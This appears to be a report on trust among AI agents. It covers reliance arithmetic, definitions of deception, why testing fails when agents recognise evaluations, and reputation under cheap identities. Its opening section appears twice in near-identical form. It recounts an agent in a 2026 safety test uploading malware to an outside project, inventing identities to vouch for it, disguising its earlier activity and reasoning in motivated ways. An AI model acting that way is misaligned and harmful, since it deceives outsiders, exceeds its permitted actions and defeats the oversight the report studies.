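# Trust among AI agents that can deceive, and the assurance that could restore it

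## What trust between agents means and why cooperation needs it

An AI agent is an AI model given instructions, memory and tools so that it can pursue a task over many steps. Agents increasingly deal with agents that work for other people, and each must decide how far to rely on the other. Suppose a small importer's purchasing agent has to pay a supplier in a currency for which it has no account, and an unfamiliar agent offers to make the payment for a low fee. The importer will save some money if the other agent does the job, but will lose much more than that if it misdirects the funds, whether through malice or incompetence. The purchasing agent must accept or refuse the offer while knowing almost nothing about the agent that made it.

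It isn't even obvious who that party is. The stranger's behaviour depends on its configuration, which consists of its model weights (the numbers that training produces), instructions, memory, tools and surrounding code. The purchasing agent exchanges messages with an instance, one running copy, and many other instances can share the same configuration. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can answer for it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of what can go wrong when AI agents interact, notes that developers can spread the cost of training one system over millions of instances, so having many copies is the normal case. A human payments clerk has one body, one history and one name, but an AI agent's name can cover many instances with different histories. An operator's good credit is weak evidence about an instance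 whose instructions somebody changed overnight.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most later discussion of trust starts from the distinction between trust and reliance that the philosopher Annette Baier drew in *Trust and Antitrust* (1986). Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they relied on his habits and not on his good will. Similarly, a shopper who has stopped trusting the people around her may still rely on their fear of the security guards to keep them from poisoning the food. Baier defines trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". On her account, A trusts B with some valued thing C, and usually leaves B some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who paints the nursery purple to improve it has acted in an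 untrustworthy way, however kind the motive. Likewise, the importer would be trusting the stranger with one invoice, and a stranger that also renegotiated the supply contract would have failed that trust.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, brought the idea to software agents. Their opponent was the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. They conceded half of this: if trust is only a probability, we should drop the word. But the probability has to come from somewhere, and in their account it comes from beliefs about the trustee (the party relied on) that the trustor (the party relying) holds. The trustor must believe that the trustee is competent, that it is disposed to do the task, and that circumstances will let it. In their model the degree of trust is the product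 of the trustor's confidence in each:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

A stranger with a sound motive and an unreliable banking connection might score 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.9, and another with a good connection and a doubtful motive might score 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.7. Both come to about 0.62. A backup connection would fix the first case but not the second, which is a fairly good reason to keep the parts separate. The model also assumes that the parts are independent, which seems questionable for agents that can deceive, because an agent able enough to do a hard job well is often also able to hide that it doesn't intend to.

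In this report, trust means being willing to rely on another party despite standing to lose something if that party fails or betrays you. Some formal models measure it by how much less one party checks on the other. Trustworthiness means deserving that reliance. Either can exist without the other, since people trust con artists and often don't trust honest strangers.

In *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011) thought that the vocabulary of trust could be applied to machines, with care. They treated trust as a general class with special cases under it, as a programmer might. In the general class, a trustor delegates something that matters to it, accepts a risk and expects a gain; the trustee may not know it is being trusted. Trustor and trustee can each be human or artificial, and they can meet physically or electronically, which makes eight cases.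 Philosophers have usually discussed only one of these, trust between two humans who meet face to face. Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf claimed only that a program's behaviour would look like trusting behaviour to an observer, not that the program experiences trust as a person does. A developer has to write down explicit criteria for that behaviour at the start. They also insisted that any account of trust in an artificial agent include the people who design and deploy it.

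Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, argues that the concept of trust does not apply to AI. He draws five marks of trust from the philosophical literature: confidence that the trustee will act, belief in its competence, vulnerability to it, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief that the trustee acts from good will or a sense of obligation. He argues that AI can meet the first three but not the last two, because it has no feelings that our dependence could affect and cannot bear moral responsibility. In his view, accounts of trust that require only a good prediction of the trustee's behavior actually describe reliance. For example, if a sexist employer treats the women on his staff decently for fear of the law, they can rely on him, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Ryan also worries that calling an AI system trustworthy can let the firms that built it avoid responsibility when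 it does harm.

I think most of this is right about what the word means, and that the worry about responsibility is justified in practice.

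## What trust between agents means and why cooperation needs it

An AI agent is an AI model joined to instructions, memory and tools so that it can pursue a task over many steps. Agents increasingly deal with agents that work for other people, and each must decide how far to rely on the other. Suppose a small importer's purchasing agent has to pay a supplier in a currency for which it has no account, and an unfamiliar agent offers to make the payment for a low fee. The importer saves some money if the other agent does the job, but loses much more than that if the other agent misdirects the funds, whether through malice or incompetence. The purchasing agent must decide whether to accept the offer while knowing almost nothing about the other agent.

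It isn't even obvious who that party is. The stranger's behaviour depends on its configuration, which consists of its model weights (the numbers that training produces), instructions, memory, tools and surrounding code. The purchasing agent exchanges messages with an instance, one running copy, and many other instances can share the same configuration. The operator is the person or organisation that runs the agent and can answer for it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI agents interact, notes that developers can spread the vast cost of training one system over millions of instances. A human payments clerk's body, history and name all belong to one person, but an AI agent's equivalents can be separate, so an operator's good reputation is weak evidence about an instance whose instructions somebody changed overnight.

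### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) separates trust from mere reliance, defining trust as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will". Kant's neighbours, who used his regular habits as a clock, might have felt disappointed if he had slept in one day, but hardly betrayed, because they were relying on his habits and not on his good will. A shopper who has stopped trusting the people around her may still rely on their fear of the security guards to keep them from poisoning the food. In Baier's account, A trusts B with some valued thing C, and usually leaves B some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to improve the nursery by painting it purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the motive. Similarly, the importer would be trusting the stranger with one invoice, and a stranger that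 also renegotiated the supply contract would have failed that trust.

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, worked out what such an attitude would consist of in a software agent. Their opponent was the economist Oliver Williamson, who held that in commerce the word "trust" adds nothing to a calculation of risk. They conceded half of this: if trust is only a probability, we should drop the word. But the probability has to come from somewhere. In their account it comes from what the trustor (the party that relies) believes about the trustee (the party it relies on): that the trustee is competent, that it is disposed to do the task, and that circumstances will let it. The degree of trust is the product of the trustor's confidence in each:

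degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

A stranger with a sound motive and a flaky banking connection might score 0.7 × 0.99 × 0.9, and another with a good connection and a doubtful motive might score 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.7. Both come to about 0.62, but a backup connection would help with the flaky bank and not with the doubtful motive, which is a fairly good reason to keep the parts separate. The model assumes that the parts are independent. This looks questionable for agents that can deceive, because an agent able to do a hard job well is often also able to hide that it doesn't intend to.

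Here, trust means willingness to rely on another party when its failure or betrayal would cause a loss. Some formal models measure trust by how much less one party checks on the other. Trustworthiness means deserving that reliance. People can trust someone who doesn't deserve it, such as a con artist, and they often don't trust honest strangers.

In *Developing Artificial Agents Worthy of Trust*, Grodzinsky, Miller and Wolf (2011) thought that the vocabulary of trust could fit machines. They modelled trust as a programmer would, as a general class with special cases. In the general class, a trustor delegates something that matters to it, accepts a risk and expects a gain; the trustee may not know this. Trustor and trustee can each be human or artificial, and they can meet physically or electronically, which makes eight cases. Only one of these, two humans face to face, is trust in the traditional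 sense. The three authors required only that a program's behaviour look like trust to an observer, and did not claim that it experiences trust as a person does. They pointed out that a developer must begin by writing down the criteria for that behaviour, which people rarely do for themselves. They also insisted that any account of trust in an artificial agent include the humans who design and deploy it.

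*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that trust does not extend to machines. Ryan finds five marks of trust in the philosophical literature: confidence that the trustee will act, belief in its competence, vulnerability to it, the possibility of betrayal, and a belief that it acts from good will or a sense of obligation. He argues that AI can meet the first three but not the last two, because it cannot feel moved by our dependence on it and cannot bear moral responsibility. In his view, accounts of trust that require only a good prediction describe reliance. He borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff decently because he fears the law. They can rely on him, but it would be odd to say that they trust him. Ryan also worries that calling an AI system trustworthy lets the firms behind it evade responsibility for the harm it does.

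Ryan's objection seems mostly right about the word "trust", and the worry about responsibility holds whatever word one picks. Ryan was writing about narrow AI, which is built for specific or limited tasks, but handling a wider range of tasks does not by itself give a system feelings or make it answerable. The objection helps less with deciding what to do. Ryan's contrast cases are lifts, computers and dogs, and nobody has to reason strategically about a lift. *Trusting Intelligent Machines*, by Andras, Esterle and colleagues, describes an intermediate kind of trust. Besides "inductive" trust, which rests on past behaviour, and "moral" trust, which rests on shared values, it includes "social" trust, in which the trustor treats the machine as pursuing its own goals and works out how to respond. Dealing with an agent that may be hiding something requires that sort of reasoning, whether or not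 anyone can properly feel betrayed by it.

### Why distrust may be the default

Hammond and colleagues argue that agents of this kind may start out with very little trust. These agents can persuade, deceive, and obscure what they are doing, and their deployers can run them remotely and create or destroy them easily. Humans and other agents therefore have little reason to take their conduct at face value. Because nobody can tell honest agents from dishonest ones, honest agents suffer too, and deals that would have benefited both sides never happen. Hammond and colleagues expect this to cause economic inefficiency and political and social harm.

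Good everyday performance would not show that an agent can be trusted either, because the agent may come under extreme pressure to defect when the stakes are high. Hammond and colleagues compare this to the origins of the First World War. On one hypothesis, Germany feared Russia's rising power, and Russia had no way to make a credible commitment (a promise others believe because breaking it is impossible or would hurt whoever made it) not to expand. If so, Russia's intentions mattered less than its inability to prove them.

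The default-distrust argument could well be wrong as a forecast of how people will behave. In *AI and Trust*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) expects people to trust conversational AI that doesn't deserve it, taking it for a friend when it is a service and perhaps a double agent for the company that controls it. Andras and colleagues report errors in both directions. People read too much into their relationships with machines, but they also tend to prefer a human forecaster even after watching an algorithm do better. The argument therefore works best as a claim about evidence, that a careful trustor who knows only that a stranger is an AI agent has very little to go on, even if many less careful people would trust it anyway.

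### When relying pays

How much evidence is enough to trust someone depends on the stakes. In *Expansion and Contraction of Trust in Social Systems*, the sociologist James Coleman describes a Norwegian shipowner who telephoned Hambros, a London merchant bank, late on a Friday. A shipyard in Amsterdam would not release his repaired ship without £200,000 in cash, and a weekend's delay would cost him at least £20,000. Within minutes, the manager at Hambros had persuaded a bank in Amsterdam to pay, without anyone signing anything. Coleman thinks the manager was deciding whether to place a bet, and that three quantities determine such a decision.

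Write p for the chance that the trustee behaves well, g for what the trustor gains if it does, and l for what the trustor loses if it doesn't. On average, relying brings in p × g and costs (1 − p) × l, while refusing brings nothing either way. Relying is therefore the better choice when p × g is greater than (1 − p) × l, which rearranges to

p > l / (g + l)

Coleman writes the same rule as odds, under which one party relies on another if p/(1 − p) exceeds l/g. If the importer's possible gain g is 20 and possible loss l is 80, the threshold for p is 80/100, or 0.8, so the stranger has to prove reliable four times in five for the importer to break even. With the same gain and a possible loss of 1,980, the threshold would be 0.99.

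The rule assumes that the trustor is risk-neutral. Castelfranchi and Falcone add a limit on acceptable damage, and the trustor refuses if the possible damage exceeds it, however unlikely that damage is. A firm that one bad payment could bankrupt would be wise to set such a limit.

A trustor can also pay to check what a partner did or whether its work is right. A perfect check would catch any misconduct in time to cancel the payment without loss. At p = 0.95, relying on the partner without the check is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 80 = 15 on average. The check eliminates the losses and raises the average to 19, so it is worth buying if it costs less than 4.

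| Chance of good conduct | Relying without a check | With a free perfect check | Most the check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −30 (so refuse, for 0) | 10 | 10 |
| 0.80 | 0 | 16 | 16 |
| 0.95 | 15 | 19 | 4 |
| 0.99 | 19 | 19.8 | 0.8 |

Checking is most valuable at the threshold, where the trustor is indifferent between trusting and not trusting. This fits Coleman's remark that trustors look for information to move their estimate away from the point of indifference. Distrust can waste money even when the deal goes through. A purchasing agent that insists on paying 10 to check a partner with p = 0.95 wastes 6 each time. Castelfranchi and Falcone count this among the harms of too little trust, along with never using some good partners. The harms of too much trust include delegating to incompetent partners and failing to supervise them.

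This arithmetic takes p as given. A deceptive agent gains by raising the trustor's estimate of p above its true value, and the arithmetic does not protect against that.

### The helping game

When one agent hands over a payment, only that agent takes a risk, but in a lot of cooperation both sides do. A simple game, which later sections also use, models this two-sided case. Two agents each choose whether to help the other, without seeing the other's choice. Helping lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 4. Each cell below lists the first agent's payoff first.

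| | Second agent helps | Second agent refuses |
|---|---|---|
| First agent helps | 3, 3 | −1, 4 |
| First agent refuses | 4, −1 | 0, 0 |

This is usually called the donation game, and *Adaptive dynamics of memory-one strategies in the repeated donation game* treats it as a special case of the prisoner's dilemma. An agent gets 1 more by refusing than by helping, whatever its partner does. If two agents meet only once and both refuse for this reason, each gets 0, but each would have got 3 if both had helped.

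Confidence alone doesn't make the agents cooperate, because an agent that is certain of its partner's help still gets 4 by refusing and only 3 by helping. Confidence matters when the partner's conduct depends on the agent's own. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) accordingly defines trust as a belief that the other party will keep its word or reciprocate even though it could gain by defecting. Suppose one agent must help first, and the partner then either returns the help or keeps the 4 and leaves. The reliance rule now applies, with a gain of 3 and a loss of 1, so the first agent should help if it thinks the chance of the help being returned is above 0.25.

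If nine strangers in ten would return the help, going first earns 2.6 on average. An agent that distrusts strangers too much, believing that only two in ten would return it, will refuse and forgo that 2.6 at every meeting. It will also stay wrong, because refusing produces no evidence about what the stranger would have done. An agent that helps first when only one stranger in ten reciprocates loses 0.6 on average each time, but it sees how strangers respond and can correct its estimate. *How Can We Trust a Robot?* (Kuipers, 2018) describes the same problem at the scale of a society, where individuals who maximise their own utility tend to exploit one another's vulnerabilities and so destroy the trust on which mutually profitable cooperation depends.

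### Assurance

If an honest agent cannot show that it is honest, the obvious remedy is to give it a way to do so. Engineers have long used "assurance" to mean structured evidence that a system meets its specification. Israelsen and Ahmed (2018), in *Dave...I can assure you ...that it's going to be all right*, call this "hard" assurance and instead survey "soft" assurances, which they define as any property or behaviour of an artificial agent that can raise or lower a user's trust. They trace the idea through research on automation and on online shopping, where others had written of "trust cues". In their view, good assurances steer people away from relying on a system too much (misuse) or too little (disuse). They recommend judging success by what users do, because in one set of experiments feedback about a system's performance raised users' reported trust without a matching change in how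 they used it.

The soft definition of assurance is too broad for agents that can deceive, because a confident tone of voice or a forged certificate also raises trust. The survey's title is a reassurance from HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The importer needs assurance in a narrower sense, meaning evidence or arrangements that give a trustor good reason to rely on a trustee.

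Arrangements belong in that definition because a trustor doesn't always need to know much about the trustee. Ramchurn and colleagues distinguish an agent's beliefs about its partners from what they call system-level trust, where the rules of the encounter force good conduct. In an open-outcry auction, everyone hears the bids, so the auctioneer cannot tamper with them, and a bidder can take part without judging the auctioneer's character. Schneier similarly observes that morals and reputation support trust between people who know each other, but laws and security technologies scale much better and let a passenger get into a stranger's car.

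In the reliance rule, evidence changes p, and many arrangements reduce l. If the stranger's operator deposited 60 with a third party, payable to the importer if the payment went astray, the importer's possible loss would fall from 80 to 20 and its threshold from 0.8 to 0.5. The importer would then have to trust the third party, much as the bank in Amsterdam trusted Hambros and did not need to know the shipowner. One well-known guarantor is usually easier to investigate than a thousand strangers, but relying on one also concentrates the risk. Andras and colleagues note that a shopper who discovers that a website's review system is flawed may lose trust in every seller on the site.

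## How the ability to deceive weakens the evidence of good behaviour

The natural way for the importer to estimate the stranger's reliability is to send ten small payments through it and see whether they arrive before deciding about the large one. This test detects incompetence well, since an agent with a bad banking connection will probably fail to deliver small payments about as often as large ones, but it is bad at detecting an agent that delivers the small payments in order to steal the large one.

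### Defining deception by behaviour

*Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines deception without crediting such an agent with human malice. It uses a philosophical definition, in which deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. It defines belief and intention by what an agent does and what it would have done in other circumstances. The paper models these circumstances with a structural causal game, a diagram of chance events, decisions and payoffs whose arrows show what affects what and what each agent can see. Changing one part of the diagram shows how the agents would have acted instead.

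An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it knew the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it known the proposition to be false. It intends to influence something if that influence is its reason for acting, so that it would have chosen differently had the effect been certain anyway. An agent S then deceives an agent T about a proposition if

1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
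2. T believes the proposition, and it is false;
3. S does not believe the proposition.

The main example is a war game. A signaller is strong nine times in ten and weak otherwise, and only the signaller knows which. It defends or retreats, and its opponent sees this before choosing whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets a payoff of 2 for escaping attack, and another 1 for doing what suits its type (defending if strong, retreating if weak). In one equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone, the signaller always defends and the opponent attacks only signallers that retreat. A weak signaller therefore gets 2 by bluffing but only 1 by retreating honestly.

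The bluff meets all three conditions. First, a weak signaller defends only to influence the opponent, since it would retreat and collect 3 if the opponent were certain to hold off. Second, the opponent acts as if it knew the signaller to be strong, and would have attacked had it known the signaller was weak. Third, the signaller doesn't believe that it is strong, because it would defend whether it was strong or weak. By the same test, a strong signaller doesn't believe that it is strong either, which is a bit odd. This doesn't make the strong signaller deceptive, because its opponent's belief is true, but it shows that "belief" is a technical term in this theory. Ward and colleagues accept that behaviour may not always reveal what an agent believes or intends.

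The definition leaves out honest mistakes. A tennis umpire who wrongly calls a ball in misleads the player, but believes the call. A submarine that sends the correct position of a minefield over a noisy channel may leave another submarine with the wrong position, but doesn't aim to. Hallucination, in which a language model states something it has made up, is harder to classify. A model that invents an invoice number and later tries to look the invoice up resembles the umpire. A model that would give the same number whether or not the invoice existed doesn't, by the functional test, believe the invoice exists. Whether it is deceiving then depends on whether it gave the number to get a payment approved.

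An agent can also pass on false information because a third party has manipulated it. If a fraudster plants a false account number in an email and the stranger's agent passes it on in good faith, it is the fraudster who has deceived the importer. The importer loses its money in all these cases, but the remedies differ. Better training data might reduce hallucination, but it would do little about an agent that misleads people because it benefits from doing so.

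An agent can also deceive without making a false statement. The signaller in the war game, for example, never states anything. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, note that an agent can steer someone's decision by choosing which true facts to disclose.

A program can check for deception in very small games. The one in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) goes through every possible situation and tests the conditions for deception in each. In one of the games, an agent reports a number to a second agent, which bets on it, and the first agent gains by misreporting only one time in ten. The second agent's best policy is to keep believing the reports because they are usually honest, so the occasional lie benefits the first agent. The check needs an honest policy for comparison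 and a complete list of situations, and nobody can list every situation that an agent with an email account and a payment service might meet.

### What ten passes prove

The opponent in the war game learns nothing by watching the signaller defend. It put the chance of a strong signaller at 0.9 beforehand, and since both types defend, it should still put it at 0.9 afterwards. Good conduct is informative only to the extent that an untrustworthy agent would have behaved differently. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, makes this exact:

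odds of a deceiver afterwards = odds beforehand × (chance that a deceiver behaves this way ÷ chance that an honest agent does)

In an invented example, 5% of the agents offering payment services are deceivers, so the odds that a given agent is a deceiver start at 5 to 95. If honest agents pass any one test 99% of the time, they pass ten in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. If deceivers pass each test only half the time, they pass all ten with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. Ten passes therefore divide the odds by about 926, and the probability that the agent is a deceiver falls from 5% to about 0.006%.

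If deceivers recognise nine tests in ten and behave on those exactly as honest agents do, their chance of passing a test rises to 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.941, and their chance of passing ten rises to about 0.54. Ten passes then reduce suspicion only to about 3.1%. If deceivers recognise every test, the ratio in the formula is 1 and suspicion stays at 5%.

| Tests that deceivers recognise | Suspicion after ten passes | Passes needed to get below 1% | Suspicion after one failed test |
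|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.006% | 3 | 72% |
| Nine in ten | 3.1% | 33 | 24% |
| All | 5% | No number is enough | 5% |

Failures become less informative too, because more of them come from honest agents having a bad day.

How much this matters depends on the stakes. An untested stranger from this population meets the importer's original threshold of 80%, but not the 99% that the importer needs when it could lose 1,980. If we ignore honest agents' rare slips, passing ten tests is enough to meet the higher threshold when deceivers recognise no tests, but not when they recognise nine in ten.

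The middle row may also be too optimistic about further testing, because it treats each test as a fresh chance to catch any deceiver. If instead nine deceivers in ten recognise every test and the tenth recognises none, testing can catch only the tenth, and suspicion never falls below 4.5%. The importer's trial payments could fail to expose a thief who doesn't recognise them as tests, because such small sums may not be worth stealing.

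Developers' safety claims depend on the same ratio. Redwood Research recounts that in April 2026 the AI company Anthropic argued that its assessment would probably have detected any coherent misalignment in its model Mythos Preview. If so, a clean assessment is strong evidence against such misalignment. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) was more cautious about its own tests of Mythos Preview and another Anthropic model. Neither model spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, but AISI could not rule out that they behaved well because of evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be under test.

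### The test of July 2026

AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. Each agent had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. To measure the models' maximum capabilities, AISI gave them internet access and switched off their developers' filters against cyberattacks. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, took 17 of them, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

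Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) summarises Anthropic's account of the worst run. The instructions mistakenly ruled out the intended route. Mythos 5 first tried permitted approaches, which failed. It then noticed that a machine in the test network contacted GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and decided to upload malware to a project there, expecting the machine to download it. The project's developers had no connection to the test. The agent opened an account through Tor, an anonymity network, submitted the malicious code as a proposed change, and emailed the maintainers while posing as a human user. An outside developer ran some of the agent's other code in isolation and warned the maintainers. The agent then created a second false identity to vouch for the change.

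AISI found that when someone publicly challenged the code, the agent also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

This was at least attempted deception by Ward and colleagues' definition. The agent invented a supporter to win approval, and would not have needed one if approval had been certain. It had made the account itself, so it was hardly mistaken about who was behind it. It is unclear whether the agent took the maintainer for a real person, since it had referred to the people it was targeting as "personas". A lie to a simulated person is still an attempt to produce a false belief, but what the agent believed about the maintainer affects how worrying the episode is.

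In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this for AISI by replaying the run from the moment when Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code. They edited the summary of past work that a long-running agent uses to keep its place, adding as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the test and that the internet was real. The agent then carried on, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions. Separately, they asked the agent whether attacking would harm a real person and whether the attack was within the scope of the task.

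After about four additions, Mythos 5 gave the right answers more than half the time. With all 16 additions, it still attacked in every replay. Adding a section that explicitly told it not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 replays.

The agent gave poor arguments that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, but many human programmers keep such files. It also cited the clock's 2026 date, but that date was correct. All the clearly invalid arguments supported the conclusion that let the attack continue, and Järviniemi and colleagues think this is probably a form of motivated reasoning.

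Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of 43 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) covers all nine. Bot Mutiny reports that the company called the conduct in the worst run "a severe form of dishonesty". Anthropic also ran its own replays. From early points in the run, Mythos 5 began the attack 83% of the time. The figure fell to 13% when Anthropic inserted a remark into the model's earlier reasoning that real people could get hurt. From the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in only 5% when the edited transcript showed that the developers were real. Anthropic tentatively calls this "momentum".

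A reminder about real people worked in Anthropic's investigation but not in AISI's, probably because of timing. AISI intervened when the attack was already under way, and Anthropic's later replays had much the same result. If Mythos 5 had believed, in Ward and colleagues' sense, that the maintainer was simulated, learning otherwise should have changed its behaviour, but late in the run it changed very little. This isn't conclusive, because an agent can discount a line in a summary, but it suggests that "it thought this was a simulation" describes what the agent wrote better than it explains what the agent did.

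Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 similar simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 32%, though Astra usually reasoned that its tool results were fabricated. None of the other six exceeded 8%. Some of those low scores are hard to interpret, for the reason given in the Bayesian example. Anthropic's newer models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, but they also suspected an alignment test far more often, so the investigators would not confidently attribute the drop to better alignment. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but it mostly cited practical obstacles as its reasons for stopping.

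### How often, and why

The incident shows that an agent can invent people, keep up the pretence and adjust it when challenged, all without being told to deceive. The agent failed, but AISI thought that in several cases it failed only narrowly, and because people were vigilant.

It is much weaker evidence of frequency. Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but those runs had internet access, no filters and a very hard task. At the other extreme, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a search of roughly 481 million transcripts, mostly from testing and training, that found four cases of unauthorised access to outside systems and nothing else as severe. But a first scan found possible signs of internet access in only 9.2 million of them, and most agents in the rest presumably had no outside system to attack. Searches can also miss cases. Järviniemi and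 colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged one of the four, because the model's reasoning made its actions look legitimate. The importer would need the rate among payment agents with something to steal, and neither figure is a good estimate of that.

Experts also disagree about motive. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell stresses the human choices behind the incident: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, is more struck that agents from several developers keep choosing methods that nobody authorised. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that one of its agents had falsely denied its own conduct. This is another example, but it does not settle the disagreement.

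AISI thinks Mythos 5 deceived people as a by-product of pursuing its task. That seems the best reading of the evidence, but it's only partly reassuring. An agent that deceives only when honest methods fail will pass every easy test honestly, without needing to recognise that it's being tested. And the importer may not find out that a job is hard until the agent is halfway through it.

### Missing tells and extra records

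People judge strangers partly by signs that are hard to fake. Most of us get nervous when we lie, and other people sometimes notice. An AI agent doesn't get nervous, and developers train models on human approval, which rewards them for sounding trustworthy whether or not they are. Mirsky and colleagues similarly point out that an agent can show confidence, warmth and apparent empathy without being competent.

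Human tells are easy to overrate, since con artists can make a living from deception. The greater loss with AI agents is probably that one piece of behaviour implies less about another. A person who explains clearly why it would be wrong to trick a stranger into running malware is probably not about to do it. In Järviniemi and colleagues' replays, six of seven models often said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person, but attacked anyway when left to continue the task. When the question was simply whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and actions was clear in only three of them. Even so, interviewing an agent about its principles looks like a weak test of how it will act.

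However, investigators can study an AI agent in ways they could not study a human liar. AISI could read Mythos 5's step-by-step reasoning, return the model to the point before it submitted the code, change the information it had and run the scenario 25 times. Researchers can also examine a model's internal states, the numbers it computes as it works. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses one attempt to use them to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested.

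This is a strong reply, because AISI could not have understood the incident without such records. But the written reasoning comes from the model under investigation, and Järviniemi and colleagues concede that it's unclear how to verify it. Mythos 5's reasoning often contained a bad argument that the victim wasn't real, with no admission for a monitor to find.

The maintainer had none of this evidence in any case. People protected the project by examining the code, and one of them ran the agent's files somewhere safe. The importer would be in much the same position, because the stranger's operator holds its logs and may withhold them or alter them before sharing them.

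## How copying and replacement undermine identity and reputation

The importer can't read the stranger's logs, but it could ask how the stranger treated earlier customers. People choose builders and hotels this way. A reputation is a shared record of past conduct attached to an identity. It saves each new customer from running its own tests, and it gives the stranger a reason to behave well, because future customers will hear about this job. But an AI agent can drop its name after cheating someone, use a thousand names at once, or keep one name while its operator replaces the whole system behind it.

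### Reputation as a feedback loop

*Dissociative Identity* (Hu, Rong and Van Kleek, 2026) describes reputation as a loop. An agent does something, other people judge it, their judgements build up in a record under the agent's name, and the record affects who will deal with the agent next. An agent that wants future business therefore has a reason to do better. For example, an Uber driver with poor ratings may get fewer passengers, and Uber can remove drivers whose rating falls below a threshold.

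The helping game, in which helping costs the helper 1 and gives the partner 4, shows how strong the loop has to be. Suppose two agents meet repeatedly, and each helps until the other refuses, then never helps again. Write w for the weight of each round relative to the one before it, which could simply be the chance that there will be another round. Helping every time is worth 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). Refusing brings in 4 once and nothing afterwards. Helping is at least as good when

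3/(1 − w) ≥ 4, or w ≥ 1/4

Two agents need only a modest chance of meeting again to keep helping each other, but agents in a large group need a much higher one. If 100 agents meet in random pairs and each remembers only its own dealings, an agent that refuses to help loses the future help of just one of the other 99, and the required weight on the future rises from 1/4 to about 0.97. A shared record brings it back down to 1/4, because every later partner can see the refusal.

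Real records have gaps, and Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund, whose result Hu and colleagues cite, worked out how many cooperation can survive. Suppose agents help everyone except partners they know to be refusers, and let q be the chance that an agent knows its partner's record. A helper gains 4 and loses 1 each round, for a net of 3. A refuser loses nothing but gains 4 only from partners who don't know its record, so it averages 4(1 − q). The helper does better if q is greater than the loss from helping divided by the gain from being helped, which is again 1/4. If partners know the record one time in ten, a refuser averages 3.6 a round, more than the helper's 3. If they know it half the time, the refuser averages only 2.

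The record also has to show whom an agent refused to help, because otherwise agents that punished a cheat would look like cheats themselves. *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016) describes a scheme in which an agent keeps its good name by helping partners in good standing and refusing those in bad standing.

### Starting again under a new name

All of this assumes that an agent that refuses to help keeps its name. If new names are free, it can refuse and then meet its next partner under a new name, a tactic called whitewashing. As long as everyone helps newcomers, the cheat earns 4 a round and an honest agent earns 3. If the cheat must pay f for each new name, it earns 4 − f, so cheating no longer earns more than honesty once f is at least 1. The fee must be slightly higher if the cheat might leave before it has to buy its next name.

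Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied this problem when most cheats were people on internet forums. They retell the story of a woman who invented an eating disorder to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found her out, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse and then to another group. When last heard of, she was claiming to be dying of AIDS.

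In the model, members of a large population meet in random pairs to play a game like the helping game, and everyone can see what each name has done. Each round, a fixed share of players leaves and the same number of new players arrives. Nobody can tell a new player from an old cheat with a new name. Players also make occasional mistakes, such as pressing the wrong key.

Whitewashing would be pointless if everyone helped everyone, newcomers included, until the first refusal anywhere, and nobody ever helped again after that. A player who refused and came back under a new identity would find nobody left to exploit. But this rule is impractical in a large population, because somebody refuses by mistake almost every round and a single refusal ends all help. One malicious player could also trigger the collapse just to cause harm.

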